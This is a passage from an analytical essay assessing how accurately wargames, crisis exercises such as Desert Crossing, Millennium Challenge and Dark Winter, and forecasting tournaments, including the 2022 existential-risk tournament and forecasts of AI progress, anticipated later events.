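Players may also hold back more than real leaders would. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, the social scientists' players worried that escalation in the game might encourage escalation in the real world. Real leaders have that worry too, but players can avoid using nuclear weapons without losing a war or a country. The social scientists' game became the model for a series at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1958 and 1972. The political scientist Reid Pauly found in that series' archives that elite players rarely argued openly that nuclear weapons were immoral. Their restraint could have come from conscience, self-interest or a sense of what colleagues expected, and only some of these motives would carry over to a real crisis.

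Proud Prophet, a secret American game of June 1983, ended very differently. Paul Bracken, a professor at Yale, describes it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The players used actual war plans, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, took part. The Western side tried limited nuclear strikes to show resolve and bring the Soviet Union to negotiate. The Soviet side treated them as an attack and retaliated on a huge scale, and the simulated exchange killed about half a billion people. Bracken believes the result ended much of the administration's loose talk about limited nuclear war.

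If he is right, Proud Prophet had the influence that Sigma lacked, and that was probably good. As a forecast, it has the same weakness as Sigma, because Americans played the Soviet side and decided how Soviet leaders would interpret a small strike. A game designed to try out nuclear plans also puts its players in situations where they are likely to use them. Nobody can compare the outcome with events, since no limited nuclear strike has ever taken place. But officials didn't need a precise probability to act on the game, because learning that the other side might easily misread a "signal" was reason enough to stop relying on one.

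### The 1964 argument inside RAND

In the 1964 debate on crisis games, Robert Levine, another RAND researcher, argued against Schelling, and William Jones took Schelling's side. Jones had designed the procedures for the three European games, and Levine had taken part in at least one of them. *A Horse of Peas* recounts that the drafts circulated in RAND's internal mail. Levine republished them in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* because he thought the issues had not gone away.

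Levine worried first that people who spend days inside one scenario come to think it probable when it is only plausible. The experiments on scenarios in Istanbul and with Tetlock's experts later supported him. He also complained of "ersatz history", because the scenarios departed far from present events, and "ersatz people", because the players were unlike the leaders they represented. He thought these flaws would bias even the hypotheses that came out of a game. Finally, he expected readers to treat any result that sounded like a policy conclusion as confirmed, whether or not it had any value as evidence.

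Jones answered the charge of false history by arguing that many conflicts last, so a designer could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He correctly expected the Arab–Israeli conflict to continue into 1970 and the Greek–Turkish conflict over Cyprus to persist. But anyone could have predicted without a game that these conflicts would continue, and those predictions would not have led a planner to expect the 1967 war or Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus. Jones admitted that such games were an imperfect way to decide what forces the country would need, but he thought the alternatives, such as preparing to refight the last war, were worse.

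Schelling instead defended games as the only way to produce real misunderstandings, bluffs and failed signals, which no analyst can create alone. He reserved the word "game" for exercises in which at least two separate groups make decisions without knowing each other's plans. A game can also test whether something is obvious. A person who hides a face in a drawing can't judge how hard it is to find, because they already know where it is, so they have to show the drawing to somebody else.

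This is a good argument for playing games before sending an enemy a subtle signal. Averch and Lavin's teams kept misreading each other, and in Proud Prophet the misreading led to disaster. But the argument doesn't answer Levine, because a game can show that people might misread a signal without showing how often they would. The two men were mostly defending different uses of the same exercise. Levine had the better case on whether to treat a game's outcome as a forecast, and neither Schelling nor Jones offered a record of past games to counter it.

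### Brewer's verdict on gaming as a forecasting method

Ten years later, Brewer (1974) reviewed the purposes of games in *Gaming* and found forecasting to be a minor one. Brewer, a RAND researcher, had worked with the economist Martin Shubik on a large survey of military models and games. He thought a game could help a forecaster see which events mattered, how they might interact and what range of outcomes was possible, but generally could not identify the single most likely outcome, with its date and size.

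He distinguished between forecasting and contingency planning, two jobs that planners often confuse. A forecaster wants to be accurate, whether or not the forecast is useful. A contingency planner wants to know what to do if something happens, and may spend a lot of time on an unlikely event because it would be so harmful. Games suit contingency planning. Preparing for a crisis that never comes is not necessarily a mistake, but forecasting one would count as an error.

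Brewer also listed reasons why game outcomes differ from real ones. Designers often remove awkward institutions so that play can proceed, and players then use their resources far more efficiently than a real government could. Simulated time passes too quickly. Analysts draw conclusions about whole bureaucracies from watching a handful of individuals, though nobody in the room has acted out how those bureaucracies behave. Of the 132 models, simulations and games the Pentagon was using at the end of 1971, only one had international politics as its main purpose.

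His most useful proposal was to compare the results of old games with what later happened. This would show which assumptions about an opponent kept turning out wrong, and which forecasters were any good. He saw no reason not to do this routinely, though he had made only what he called a rather unsystematic start. The documents needed for a better attempt are now becoming available. In 2024 Schneider said that the Hoover Institution had about 1,300 wargaming documents to publish over the following year, including records of six Sigma games. A researcher could list every dated event that the control team wrote into those scenarios, including both Ho Chi Minh's speech in New York and the landing at Da Nang, and count how many took place.

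## Exercises since 1990 compared with what followed

The Sigma games gave officials a sound warning about Vietnam, but most of the events in their timelines never took place. Scoring an exercise requires judging its premise, the players' decisions and the organisers' findings separately. The organisers write the premise, such as an attack or a collapsing government, before the players arrive. The players then decide how to respond. Afterwards the organisers list the weaknesses that came to light, such as missing supplies or agencies that each thought another was in charge. Journalists usually call an exercise prophetic because of its premise, the only one of the three parts that does not come from the play.

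### RAND's "Day After" exercises

In the early 1990s RAND began a series of exercises called "The Day After...", a format it has since used for crises over AI. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the first set, which RAND ran for the US Air Force. Teams read a scenario in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a nonaligned country, and had to work out a policy. No nuclear attack has followed, but the exercises did not forecast one, because the organisers had chosen the attack as the starting point.

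RAND then applied the format to computer networks. From January to June 1995, senior security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies played "The Day After... in Cyberspace" for the Pentagon, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). The Christian Science Monitor's *US Worries About Growing Threat Of 'Cyberwar' in Information Age* describes the scenario, in which Iranian forces advance on Saudi Arabia in 2000. As the United States gathers its allies, hidden programs knock out telephone and power networks, disrupt banks and make planes and trains crash.

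The exercise reported in *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) imagined Iran marching on Saudi Arabia in 2000 and a wave of cyberattacks paralysing the American military. Neither happened. The report's general conclusion, that such a conflict has no front line because any networked system can be attacked, has held up better. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity in western Ukraine, although only for a few hours.

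*Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), a brief on the exercise by the same researchers, reports that participants took the danger more seriously the more they learned about it and debated it. Their concern may have grown because they learned more, or because they dwelt on a scenario, which also led Tetlock's experts to raise their probabilities. RAND couldn't separate these explanations because it had no second group that studied the subject without the scenario. The researchers granted that commercial developers might fix the vulnerabilities on their own.

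Iran was a common adversary in war games at the time. *Iran and the Virtual Reality of US War Games* (1995), published by the Middle East research group MERIP, describes Global 92, which brought nearly 1,000 officers and planners to the Naval War College in late 1992. In its main scenario, set in 2002, an assassin has killed Saddam Hussein, Shia forces in Basra have declared independence, and Iran invades Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and threatens to use nuclear weapons. In fact, Saddam Hussein was still in power in 2002. The scenario resembles the Gulf War of 1991 with Iran in Iraq's place, which suggests that the designers relied on that war as much as on forecasts of future conflict.

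### Desert Crossing and the occupation of Iraq

Desert Crossing has the best reputation of any recent exercise. General Anthony Zinni, who led US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, realised in the late 1990s that he had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none to rebuild Iraq. In mid-1999 he brought together more than 70 people from the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the CIA and other agencies for what the Hoover Institution calls a seminar. They heard a draft plan for managing change in Iraq and discussed its phases, risks and gaps.

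*Desert Crossing* (2007), a post on the blog A Horse of Peas, points out that the scenario mostly concerned events inside Iraq that might draw the United States in. In 2003, by contrast, the United States invaded by choice.

The warnings from the 1999 war game on Iraq were much closer to what followed. The Lawrence Journal-World's *'99 war game predicted invasion issues* quotes the briefings, which said that a change of regime "does not guarantee stability" and listed rival forces bidding for power, religious and ethnic splits, and aggressive neighbours. Participants also worried that Iraqis would see a new government as a puppet. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) adds that some groups expected a period of bloodshed as factions tried to eliminate their enemies. RAND's later study of the occupation describes widespread looting after Baghdad fell and an insurgency that grew from May 2003.

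Participants did less well at predicting their own government. They agreed that the United States would not intervene without coalition support unless something dire happened, such as the use of weapons of mass destruction or a humanitarian catastrophe. Neither had occurred when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, with Britain and a few other countries, over the objections of several allies. The judgement was reasonable in 1999, before a new president and the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the participants were officials forecasting their own agencies' behaviour only four years ahead.

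Zinni's plan had 400,000 troops, about 240,000 more than Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, approved in 2003. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, which obtained the documents, said the game suggests that Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000. RAND concluded that the invading force needed more troops to provide security. Desert Crossing can't show whether a larger force would have done better, because the participants took the large force as given and did not compare it with a smaller one.

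Zinni said that as war with Iraq approached, he called Central Command and told them to revisit Desert Crossing, but they had never heard of it. He was also told that the Pentagon would do all the planning. RAND found that several agencies had identified postwar problems in 2002 and early 2003, some of them very accurately, but senior officials assumed that Iraqis would welcome the troops and the country would be stable. They expected to reduce the force to between 30,000 and 40,000 troops by autumn 2003.

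Desert Crossing looks more remarkable on its own than it would have looked to an official in 2002, who had to choose among several warnings without knowing which would become famous. The one postwar problem the government did plan for in detail was a humanitarian emergency, with refugees and shortages of food, water and medicine, and it never came. Brookings' *Lesson from a Future War with Iraq* describes another wargame, about what Saddam Hussein might do to a coalition with little international support. It featured missile attacks on Israel, chaos in Jordan and fighting between Kurds and Turks in northern Iraq. Iraq fired no missiles at Israel in 2003.

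In December 2002, observers at Central Command's Internal Look exercise warned that the war plans for Iraq included no detailed planning for the period after the fighting. Anyone could confirm this by reading the plans. The Joint Chiefs of Staff arranged for a new planning group, Task Force IV, to fill the gap, but it started late, was led by a one-star general and had little influence. It had broken up by the end of March 2003, while the war was under way.

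### Millennium Challenge and the referees

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the standard example of a rigged wargame, and, unusually, both sides left detailed accounts. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the largest joint experiment in U.S. history, with over 13,500 service members at 25 locations. It was meant to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, puts the cost at $250 million. In a scenario set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 played the American force, and a Red team of 90, led by retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played an unnamed adversary that most participants took for Iraq or Iran.

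Blue issued an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper had twice tried to open talks and had seen a second group of amphibious ships move into the Gulf, so he struck first. Red fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while boats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. By Zenko's account, 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within about ten minutes.

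The organisers then brought the ships back because real paratroopers and Marines were waiting for a landing that needed a fleet and could take place only within a 36-hour window. Van Riper's memo to his superiors, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), states that the control group recorded only four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to the memo, control worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

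A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged the damage independently. A fault in the simulation, discovered later, had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit from those missiles, the number of ships lost fell by one. Red's success therefore did not depend on that fault, though other faults in a simulation of this size could have affected the result.

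After that the referees steered more and more of the game:

- On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red had to switch on some of its air defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them.
- Red could not use its chemical weapons, and from 3 August Blue's own senior adviser controlled where they were.
- On 5 August Blue could not assemble enough force to take four disputed islands, so control had Red's troops on two of them surrender.
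- Blue could not locate the Red commander, so control fed it his position each day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

Van Riper also describes a raid on a terrorist group that Blue's commander presented as proof that a new intelligence database worked. The information behind the raid had come straight from a special operations cell in the control group. Staff later worked backwards to tie the raid to the database.

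This need not be a scandal in a training event, where stopping because a simulation sank the ships on the third day would send thousands of troops home. The problem was that officials used the later stages as evidence. According to Zenko, they told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its main concepts. In a passage Zenko quotes from its own report, the command conceded that free play shrank until "the end state was scripted". General Kernan, who led the command, had promised before the exercise that it was free play and that Red could win, but he later said he wished he had not used the phrase "free play". *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) summarises a press briefing that September in which he stressed that the exercise had been first and foremost an experiment.

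An experiment has to allow the thing being tested to fail, and it cannot do so if the sponsor assumes its equipment works. In Unified Vision, an exercise held the year before Millennium Challenge, the controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of Red's buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. In Millennium Challenge, which was set in 2007, Blue fired 117 missile interceptors, although the first 50 were not due until 2008.

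Van Riper had an interest in the result too. Zenko describes him as a prominent sceptic of the new concepts who set out to expose their shortcomings by winning. That made him a good choice to play the enemy, but his moves may not show what Iraq or Iran would have done. Kernan told him that the real enemy would never have acted that way. Blue's commander, Lieutenant General Bell, thought Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to, and went on to set up at least 20 such opposing teams.

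In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the opening campaign matched the scripted victory better than the unscripted defeat, since Iraq sank no American ships and its army lost in about three weeks. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), which announced the memo's release, quotes the view that the memo's findings foreshadowed the challenges of the invasion, which gives them too much credit. The insurgents who came later used cheap weapons against an expensive army, but officials had known since Vietnam that this could work. A closer match for Red's attack came twenty years later in the Black Sea, where Ukraine sank Russian warships with missiles fired from shore and with explosive boats.

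### Dark Winter and what the organisers put in

Organisers can influence a result without overruling anyone, because they write the briefing. Dark Winter, held on 22–23 June 2001, simulated a secret smallpox attack on the United States. Former senior officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the disease spread to 25 states and 15 other countries during the thirteen simulated days.

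Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* reports that the scenario, which assumed each patient would infect ten others, could reach three million infections and one million deaths. J. Michael Lane, a former head of the US government's smallpox eradication programme, said that patients in the field rarely infected more than two or three. Starting from one patient, ten infections per case would produce 1,000 new cases in the third round, compared with 27 at three infections per case.

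Supporters of the higher figure could point to past outbreaks. In 1970 one patient in a German hospital infected 19 people, including someone who had only briefly entered the lobby. In 1963 a traveller returning to Poland started an outbreak that caused 99 further cases. Many Americans in 2001 had never been vaccinated, so past figures might have been too low. But Lane also thought it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) adds that the organisers took most of their assumptions about the disease from an outbreak in Yugoslavia and left out the social conditions in which it had spread.

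The full script of *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) shows how much information the players were given. They learned from a briefing that a single patient had historically infected 13 to 20 others, and that the American health system had no surge capacity, meaning no room for a sudden rush of patients. The lack of surge capacity then appeared as one of the five findings published afterwards. The finding was true, but it did not come from the players. Their discussion may have made them care about it, which was probably the purpose of the exercise. Lakoff's *Unprepared* explains that biodefence advocates in this period needed to convince officials that the threat was serious.

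Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise, seems to have influenced policymakers. Nunn told Congress the next month that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", and Rumsfeld referred to the exercise several times. The government later planned to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases, partly because of such scenarios and models. Dark Winter's players had heard that as many as one person in 5,000 might have a serious reaction to the vaccine. At that rate, the full plan would have caused about 2,100 serious reactions. Lane wanted to vaccinate around 40,000 first responders instead, and the number of people actually vaccinated was closer to his figure.

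No smallpox attack has taken place. Yet hospitals did run short of staff, beds and protective equipment in 2020, when a different disease arrived.

Advance notice can cause an exercise to understate weaknesses. In May 2000, American officials held Operation Topoff, an exercise simulating a plague attack in Denver. *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) reports that the local health authorities knew the probable weekend and the possible germs, began preparing about eight weeks ahead, and recruited 25 extra staff. Any staff shortage they reported was probably smaller than a surprise attack would have caused.

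### Pandemic exercises before 2020

Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic with about 950 officials and health workers. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic, and identified social care as a weak point. This proved correct during the Covid-19 pandemic, with terrible results in care homes.

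The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, criticised the country for having prepared for the wrong pandemic. British planning assumed influenza and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. It paid little attention to stopping the spread, so ministers went into 2020 without having thought through a lockdown or mass contact tracing. Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic, found real weaknesses, but only those that such a pandemic would expose. A smaller exercise in 2016, Alice, had used a coronavirus and did discuss quarantine and contact tracing.

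Crimson Contagion, which the US health department ran from January to August 2019, also simulated an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the virus came from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The organisers reported unclear leadership, too little money and trouble supplying protective equipment, all of which recurred within a year.

The best-known exercise is Event 201, which the Johns Hopkins centre held in New York in October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19. In its scenario, a new coronavirus spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million in eighteen months. The designers had modelled the virus on SARS, which caused an outbreak in 2003, so their choice of a coronavirus was well informed. The location was wrong and the death toll was several times too high. The organisers also recommended that countries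 keep travel and trade going during a pandemic, but most governments closed their borders during Covid-19.

The same centre's earlier exercises used other viruses. Dark Winter and the 2005 exercise Atlantic Storm used smallpox, and Clade X, in 2018, used an engineered virus of a different family. Of these three and the coronavirus exercise, only the coronavirus exercise had a premise that resembled a later event.

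In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and the Munich Security Conference held a tabletop exercise about monkeypox. In the scenario, an unusual strain appears on 15 May 2022, and investigators later learn that terrorists engineered it. The real outbreak came to light in Britain in early May 2022, about a week from the fictional date, but nobody had engineered the virus. The scenario's death toll was 271 million by the end of 2023, while the real outbreak had killed about 140 people after a year. Treated as a forecast, which it was not meant to be, the scenario got the disease and the month right but overestimated deaths by a factor of nearly two million.

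### Why prophecies are easy to find

Suppose, for illustration, that institutes hold 40 exercises and that each has a 2% chance of resembling some later event. The chance that at least one will seem to have predicted an event is then 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If one does, reporters will write about it, but they have no reason to write about the others, so most readers will never hear of them.

The standard for a resemblance is also loose. A scenario has a disease, a place, a date, a death toll and a culprit, and people may be impressed if any one of them matches. If each of the 40 exercises contained five independent details, each with a 2% chance of matching, the chance of at least one match would be 98%. These figures are also invented, and real premises are not independent, as the two Iranian invasions show, but the calculation gives a rough idea of what would count as evidence. If each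 exercise instead had a single 2% chance of a match, luck would produce about one match among the 40, and four or more less than 1% of the time.

Biosecurity institutes repeatedly base exercises on diseases that specialists already worry about, and some of those diseases then break out. This explains why Event 201 and the monkeypox exercise were followed by similar outbreaks, which some people took as a sign that the organisers knew what was coming.

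### A game just before the invasion of Ukraine

Players' choices are harder to check than an exercise's premises, because the situation they faced seldom arises. One exception is a game at Marine Corps University, where faculty and students played out a Russian invasion of Ukraine shortly before the real one in February 2022. In the game, Russia advanced in several directions and gained ground, but it took heavy losses and did not win quickly. This was closer to what happened than the expectation of many officials that Kyiv would fall within days.

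The organisers deserve little credit for the premise, since Russian troops were already on the border and the American government was warning of an attack. The short horizon also helped, because with the real forces and the real map they had to judge only how the first stage of the fighting would go. They published their account on 2 March, a week after the invasion began, when they could see that the game resembled the war. Had Kyiv fallen, they might not have published it. Even so, exercises like this could build up a proper track record if organisers deposited the result of every game before the event.

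### Which part held up best

In a 2020 review of errors in professional wargames, the British wargame historian John Curry called wargames a flawed but useful tool. The record since 1990 fits that description, and the flaws and the usefulness mostly lie in different parts of an exercise.

| Exercise | Did the premise happen? | Did real decisions match? | Did the weaknesses matter later? |
|---|---|---|---|
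| "The Day After... in Cyberspace", 1995 | No | No comparable crisis | Yes, civilian networks became targets |
| Desert Crossing, 1999 | Partly; an invasion removed Saddam Hussein | No, on when the United States would intervene | Yes, there was no workable plan for rebuilding |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | No | No comparable crisis | Yes, in a different epidemic |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | No | Not testable after the scripting began | Partly, and mostly in other wars |
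| Cygnus, 2016 | Partly; a pandemic, but not influenza | No, lockdown was not in the plan | Yes, especially in social care |
| Event 201, 2019 | Largely; a coronavirus pandemic | No, most governments closed borders | Yes, including shortages of medical supplies |

The lists of weaknesses were much more accurate than the premises, but they were also easier to get right. A premise is about the future, while an inspector could find a missing plan or an empty warehouse on the day of the exercise without any players. The lists also contain items that are nearly always true. Almost any large exercise will find that agencies were unsure who was in charge, so seeing the same confusion later proves little. A better test would ask the organisers to also name the parts of the system that would work, and then count how many of each kind of judgement were right.

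The lack of surge capacity in Dark Winter and the missing reconstruction plan in Zinni's exercise suggest that organisers often know the main weakness beforehand and hold the exercise to get other people to see it. Recognising a weakness does not ensure that it is fixed. The British government had completed eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus by June 2020. The Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months.

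## How expert forecasts about AI have fared

Most exercise organisers never write down a forecast that could be scored. In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to questions about what will happen by a set date, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. AI has advanced fast enough that some forecasts made in 2022 can already be scored.

### Tournaments and superforecasters

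From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Each year the organisers asked 100 to 150 questions that the agencies thought mattered for national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. Thousands of volunteers gave the project over a million forecasts on more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

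The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. In one, reported in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a course on probability that took less than an hour. The course covered base rates, averaging and common biases such as overconfidence. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's, so a score of 0.20 would have fallen to about 0.18 or 0.19. That is a small gain, but a workshop could get it by starting with a similar course.

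Volunteers who forecast in teams did better than those who worked alone, four years in a row. This is stronger evidence for group discussion than the old Delphi experiments provide. But the teams worked together online for months and got feedback as their questions resolved. Participants in a two-day meeting have much less time and don't get that feedback.

At the end of each year the researchers put the most accurate 2% of volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, in teams together. The superforecasters stayed ahead across hundreds of questions, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if their scores had been mostly luck.

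The project combined forecasts with a formula that could push the average towards 0% or 100%. Suppose three people each say 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. With an exponent of 2, the formula squares the odds to 49 to 9, or 84%. This adjustment makes sense if each person has a different reason for expecting the event, because none of them has taken the other two reasons into account. If all three read the same briefing, 70% is already the best answer. The researchers estimated the exponent from data, which a panel on a new threat would not have.

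IARPA's questions were also easier to forecast than those security workshops face. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reasonable probability estimates for IARPA's questions fell between 10% and 90%, whereas many of the risks that worry governments have a probability of 1% or less.

Workshops could still adopt the habit of giving numerical probabilities. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy apparently took this as encouragement. Precise probabilities are also more accurate, at least when they come from skilled forecasters. When researchers rounded superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10%, accuracy fell significantly.

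### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped found, tried the method on much rarer events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and biosecurity. They answered questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, some about outcomes as far ahead as 2100.

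*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined an online group of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of argument. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

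Because the organisers could not judge in 2022 how accurate forecasts about 2100 were, they asked participants to predict each other's answers to the distant questions and gave prizes to those who came closest. People who were good at this gave lower estimates of every risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and that they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

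The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |

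Four months of discussion, with payments for persuading others, barely changed these gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt free to do so because no result would ever embarrass them by proving them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when results could prove them wrong.

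Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* had more mundane explanations. Replies to a comment could take over a week, and one participant had forgotten the argument by then. Most of their dozen teammates were anonymous. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Dropout was 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

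Delphi panels usually converge whether or not their members know anything, so the lack of convergence here isn't a failure. The two medians for an AI catastrophe, 2% and 12%, at least show a government that its advisers disagree about sixfold. But the small percentages may depend on the answer format. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An institute employee expected experts to be less sensitive to the format, but nobody had tested them.

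The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap. Most of their disagreement was therefore about things that forecasts for the next few years would not settle.

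### What had happened by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three concerned scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

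| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes reflect one surprise, the speed at which language models improved, so their combined evidence is closer to that of a single question. Treating them as independent would make the experts' probability for the full set about 65 times the superforecasters', which overstates the experts' advantage. On the olympiad alone, the experts gave a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' figure. That favours the experts, but 8.6% is still low for something that happened.

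The climate questions suggest another explanation, that the experts may simply expect more change in the technologies they follow, and in AI that change happened. Both groups expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, and the experts' forecasts were further off. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Tetlock's scenario exercises had the same problem, since taking upheaval seriously improves a forecast only when upheaval occurs.

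Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that nothing would change, or a rule that the current trend would continue. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly.

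Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been more accurate than a forecast of no change, though the evidence is weak, but they were not more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Trend extrapolation is therefore the baseline a workshop's forecasts need to beat when the technology has a measurable past, and it takes almost no effort to produce.

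The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score a lot, so a real link might not have shown up. For now, the scores can't be used to choose between 0.38% and 3% as the probability of extinction from AI. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

### Who else got AI progress wrong

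Forecasts outside the tournament have also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. Forecasters had thought a score as high as the actual result on the MATH benchmark very unlikely. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated, and paid superforecasters did worst. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

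*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same order over the following years. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies, whom outsiders usually suspect of hype, overestimated it only a little. Todd reckons that a reader would have done well to expect what these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author's mid-January prediction of how long a software task AI could complete in 2026 already looked too conservative by early March.

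Forecasts one year ahead have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores models reached, and most were close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill and the benchmark most relevant to security planners, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a cybersecurity test.

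The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. It depicts AI advancing to superintelligence during 2027 and includes dated numbers, so its predictions can be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on the measurable items at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. At 75%, a change that takes a year in the scenario would take sixteen months. The figure depends on how the predictions are weighted, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario. Even so, almost no scenario workshop has produced predictions that can be graded this way.

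### Two early workshops on the misuse of AI

Most security workshops consider who will use a technology to do harm, and how. In February 2017 research centres at Oxford and Cambridge held a meeting on this question, which led to a well-known report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. The report covered only technology that already existed in the laboratory or was plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and more common, allow new kinds of attack, and make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

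The report illustrates this with short stories. In one, criminals learn from social media that a building's security administrator likes model trains and send her an infected brochure about them. In another, a cleaning robot rolls into a finance ministry and explodes beside the minister.

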